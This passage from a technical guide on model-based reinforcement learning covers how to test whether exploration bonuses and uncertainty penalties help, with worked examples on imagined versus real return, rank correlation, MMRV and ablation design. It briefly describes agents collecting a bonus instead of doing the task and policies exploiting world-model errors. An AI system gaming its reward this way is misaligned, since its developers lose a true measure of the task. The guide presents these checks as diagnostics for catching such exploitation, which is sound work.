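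Filters and reduced rewards can only limit the errors that their estimator detects. MOReL's threshold and Liu and colleagues' filter miss any error that the ensemble members share. A detector trained on real videos, as in *HaWMPO*, could catch such an error. But the detector stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may lead the world model into errors unlike any in the detector's training data. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also removes more of the unfamiliar rollouts that the agent could learn from.

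New real data can correct an error that no estimator detected, because a failed grasp is visible in the recording. Collecting the data takes robot time, and people often have to reset the scene and judge the result. *WoVR+* used 120 real attempts per task, or 720 in total, to train the world model for its six-task experiment, as well as 100 demonstrations per task. The *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* experiments used six attempts per cycle. At that rate, MERL needed about 550 attempts to reach the high success rate, and training on real data alone needed about 620. The world model and its error control thus saved about 70 attempts but required computing time to run and repeatedly retrain a video model.

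## Testing whether the signal helped

If an agent scores higher after an engineer adds a bonus or penalty, the cause may be something other than the signal, such as the extra networks that compute it or a lucky set of random seeds. The tests below are in the order an engineer would normally run them. The early ones need only a trained agent and some test episodes, while the last needs many complete training runs.

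### Task reward in the real environment

At regular intervals, an engineer should run the task policy in the real environment without updating it and record only the task reward. Shaped return can't replace this measurement, because a bonus of 0.01 per step adds 10 points to a 1,000-step episode whatever the agent achieves, and potential-based shaping shifts every discounted return by the potential of the starting state.

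If the shaped return rises while the task reward stays flat or falls, the agent is probably collecting the bonus instead of doing the task. The bonus may be weighted too heavily, or it may not fade. If the task reward is zero throughout, the agent may not have found the reward yet, but a few failed test episodes aren't enough to show that it never succeeds. After 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

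Bahrpeyma recommends reporting task reward throughout training, not just at the end. A signal that only speeds up learning improves the early part of the curve and may not change the final score. The horizontal axis should count every environment step, including any that the agent spent exploring without a task reward.

Researchers often create a sparse-reward task by removing the dense reward from an existing benchmark. Bahrpeyma points out that such an environment can keep a smooth structure that a learned potential exploits, so success there may not carry over to tasks that were sparse from the start.

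### Imagined and real return over training

The next test compares the return the model predicts with the return the agent gets. Both must be computed with the same policy, starting states and discount factor, and neither should include the bonus. An engineer can record test episodes with the newest policy, start imagined rollouts from states in those episodes, and compare each imagined return with the discounted reward that followed that state in the recorded episode.

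Suppose the averages at four points in training are:

| Environment steps | Imagined return | Real return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 41 | 38 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 400,000 | 78 | 45 | 33 |

A constant gap between imagined and real return would do little harm. The gap's growth from 3 to 8 is a warning, although the policy is still improving. Model exploitation occurs between the last two rows, where the imagined return rises while the real return falls, so the model ranks the worse policy higher. The engineer should go back to the policy from step 300,000 and collect real data with the later one to correct the model's errors.

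The same recordings help find the cause. If the reward predictor gives wrong rewards for recorded states, it needs better data. If it is accurate there but the model's states drift from the recorded ones given the same actions, the learned dynamics are inaccurate. If both are accurate, the error probably comes from the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout.

*Dream-MPC* includes a small check of this kind on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The agent was a version of Dreamer that plans 15 steps ahead and has no uncertainty penalty. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly across three seeds with ten test episodes each.

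A check this small could reveal a severe problem that occurs in most runs, but not a less common one. If half of all training runs led to exploitation, all three runs would still look fine one time in eight. At 95% confidence, three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 63%. The ten episodes make each run's average more precise, but they don't replace additional runs. This version of the agent also averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on the task, so a model that predicted little reward anywhere would also have shown a small gap.

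### Does uncertainty predict error?

A penalty or filter based on ensemble disagreement works only if disagreement is high where the model is wrong. To test this, an engineer ranks held-out transitions by disagreement, ranks them again by actual prediction error, and compares the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation does this with one number:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of transition $i$. The result is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. (The formula assumes no ties.)

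The held-out transitions should include states that only the newest policy reaches. Here are five transitions from older policies and five from the newest:

| Older policies: disagreement | Error | Newest policy: disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

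For the older policies, only the first two transitions swap places, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$. For the newest policy, the transition with the lowest disagreement has the largest error, and $\sum d_i^2 = 20$ and $\rho = 0$. If the engineer pools all ten transitions, the correlation is 0.50. In a test set that consists mostly of old data, the newest policy's lack of correlation would barely show in the pooled result.

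A result like this means that the ensemble members share an error and the policy is exploiting it. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the members' disagreement is almost zero in the states where the error occurs. The agent needs real data from those states, or a different encoder if the current one leaves out the relevant detail.

Randomness can make a good signal look bad, because the prediction error on a random outcome, such as a coin toss, stays high even after disagreement has fallen. In a random environment, the engineer should repeat the same action from the same state several times, if possible, and compare the prediction with the average outcome. Rank correlation also ignores how much the error grows with disagreement. If transitions with twice the disagreement have ten times the error, a penalty proportional to disagreement will be too weak on the transitions with the largest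 errors.

*Dream-MPC* tests whether disagreement between critics, used as a measure of uncertainty, tracks the error in their value estimates on a task where a simulated dog must run. Across episodes, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for the policy alone, 0.68 with a planner that samples many action sequences, and 0.46 with the paper's own planner. Disagreement correlated more strongly with the episode's return, between −0.80 and −0.93. Disagreement may therefore partly reflect how badly an episode is going rather than how wrong the estimate is.

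Another experiment in the paper shows why states from the newest policy matter. An agent trained without a planner had critics that predicted the returns of its own episodes with small errors. But on episodes from a much stronger policy, they predicted almost the same value every time and greatly underestimated the returns.

### Does the model rank policies correctly?

To choose between policies, a model only has to put them in the right order. Suppose four policies have these success rates in the real environment and in two models:

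| Policy | Real | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| C | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Model 1 swaps B and C, while Model 2 swaps C and D. Both have a rank correlation of 0.8, but Model 2's mistake is much worse, because D fails far more often than C. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which takes the size of the mistake into account. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) writes it as

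$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the worst mistake that involves it. Model 1 scores $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.025$ and Model 2 scores $(0 + 0 + 0.35 + 0.35)/4 = 0.175$. Lower is better.

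In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to a video world model they had trained on its own multi-step predictions so that errors would build up more slowly. They ran three robot policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with five real and 11 simulated rollouts for each policy and task. They scored the policies by the share of stages completed, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. MMRV was 0.006 for their model and 0.053 for the original. Both models made the tasks look easier than they are.

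They also report Pearson correlation rather than rank correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and it was 0.822 for their model and 0.796 for the original. If each figure covers all nine combinations of policy and task, the 95% interval around 0.822 is roughly 0.35 to 0.96, so the difference between the two models means little.

The real rankings are uncertain too. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, five trials each will put them in the wrong order 14% of the time and produce a tie another 21%. Scoring partial progress reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The Veo study had more data, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and its world model ranked eight policy variants accurately.

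Calculating a correlation across several tasks can hide mistakes in ranking policies. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. If a model swaps the two policies' success rates on each task, the Pearson correlation over all four numbers is still 0.96, because the model still predicts higher success rates on the easy task. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for transferring skills from human videos to robots, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, but checks rankings within each task with MMRV.

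A model that ranks policies badly shouldn't be used to choose which policy to keep, even if its predictions look accurate. Prediction error on held-out data can't replace real trials. *AutoEval* (2025) found that automated tests on the real robot matched human-run robot tests better than this error or a conventional simulator did.

### Better prediction without better control

A model can get better at prediction without improving the policy that depends on it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to make accurate one-step predictions, but the controller needs accuracy in the states that determine whether the task succeeds.

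One study compared prediction quality with task reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running cheetah. Models that predicted better on test data from expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when the test data came from across the whole state space. Prediction error is therefore more useful when measured in states that a good policy visits.

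Lambert and colleagues also searched for changes to a cart-and-pole model that would lower the reward without making predictions worse. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to an average of 98 over five trials, while predictions on test data became slightly more accurate. The experiment shows that a model can predict well and still lead to poor control, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because ordinary training doesn't search for such changes.

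Giving more weight to training data near the best trajectory improved learning from small datasets. However, this weighting requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and the controller did worse when all the data was too close to it.

Better predictions can still help the policy. Bardhan and colleagues raised a robot policy's average progress on a real block-picking task from 35% to 56% by fine-tuning it on 50 rollouts from their original model, and to 67% by using 50 rollouts from their more accurate model instead. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes mixed evidence, including a study in which each further gain in accuracy helped the policy less. If a new signal improves the model's predictions but not the task reward, the agent may be collecting data about things that don't affect the task.

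### Isolating the effect of the signal

The final test compares complete training runs that differ only in the signal. They should have the same world model, network sizes, number of environment steps and number of updates, as in Khanzada and Kwon's comparison of exploration signals for driving. The most useful versions to compare with the full agent are:

| Version | Change | If it does as well as the full agent |
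|---|---|---|
| Weight of zero | The ensemble still trains, but the reward excludes its signal | The gain comes from the rest of the design |
| Constant bonus | Every state earns the current average bonus | The gain comes from longer episodes or larger rewards |
| Shuffled bonus | States in a batch exchange their bonuses at random | It doesn't matter which states earn the bonus |
| Frozen signal | The signal stops updating partway through training | The signal doesn't need to keep adapting |

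Testing with the bonus weight set to zero matters most for methods with several models. In Seyde and colleagues' experiments, the version without optimism kept most of the gain on several tasks. A shuffled bonus has the same values as the real one, so it also tests whether random variation in the reward is enough to help. Disagreement usually grows along an imagined rollout, so the shuffle should swap values only between rollouts at the same step.

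Bahrpeyma recommends the frozen version, a comparison against the best fixed potential, and a test with a deliberately misleading signal. If a slightly wrong signal ruins the agent's performance, the method will probably be fragile in practice, where signals are rarely exact.

*Dream-MPC* tested removing the uncertainty penalty from the planner in agents that had already finished training. The score fell from 596 to 583 on Acrobot, from 531 to 524 on humanoid running and from 4,348 to 4,239 on humanoid reaching, while success on a button-pressing task rose from 67% to 100%. The test used three seeds, so all of these differences could be chance. The paper reports that the penalty mattered more when the planner was also active during training.

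When added to the planner of a trained TD-MPC2 agent, the same penalty cut the score on humanoid reaching from 5,037 to 399. The penalty multiplies the critics' average estimate by their spread, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred. This may explain the drop, because scores on the reaching task are much higher than on the other tasks. An engineer should therefore repeat the ablation whenever the agent or the reward scale changes.

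Detecting a small effect requires many seeds. Suppose a signal raises average success from 50% to 60%, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five seeds per version, the difference is only about one standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer would need about 35 seeds per version. Detecting a 30-point gain would take only about four or five.

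*Dream-MPC* calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the existing runs with replacement and averages each sample. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Three runs allow only ten different samples, so the method gives little information about a single task, but more about an average over the paper's 24 tasks.

Every version also needs the same amount of tuning. If an engineer tries 20 equally good settings of the bonus, the best will look about 1.9 standard errors better than average by chance. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this advantage.

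At least one test environment should contain a noise source the agent can trigger, such as the noisy television. The engineer compares each version's performance with and without the noise, and logs how long the agent spends near the source. If the bonus there stays high after many visits, the signal includes aleatoric uncertainty or fades too slowly. Lowering the bonus's weight would reduce useful exploration as well as the distraction, so it's better to change how the bonus is calculated.

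*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) warns that curiosity based on model error can also waste data on things irrelevant to the task. A second environment could therefore include something predictable but useless, such as levers that control only some lights. Disagreement about the levers should disappear once the agent has learned how they work. If the agent uses most of its data on them first, the signal has to depend on the task.
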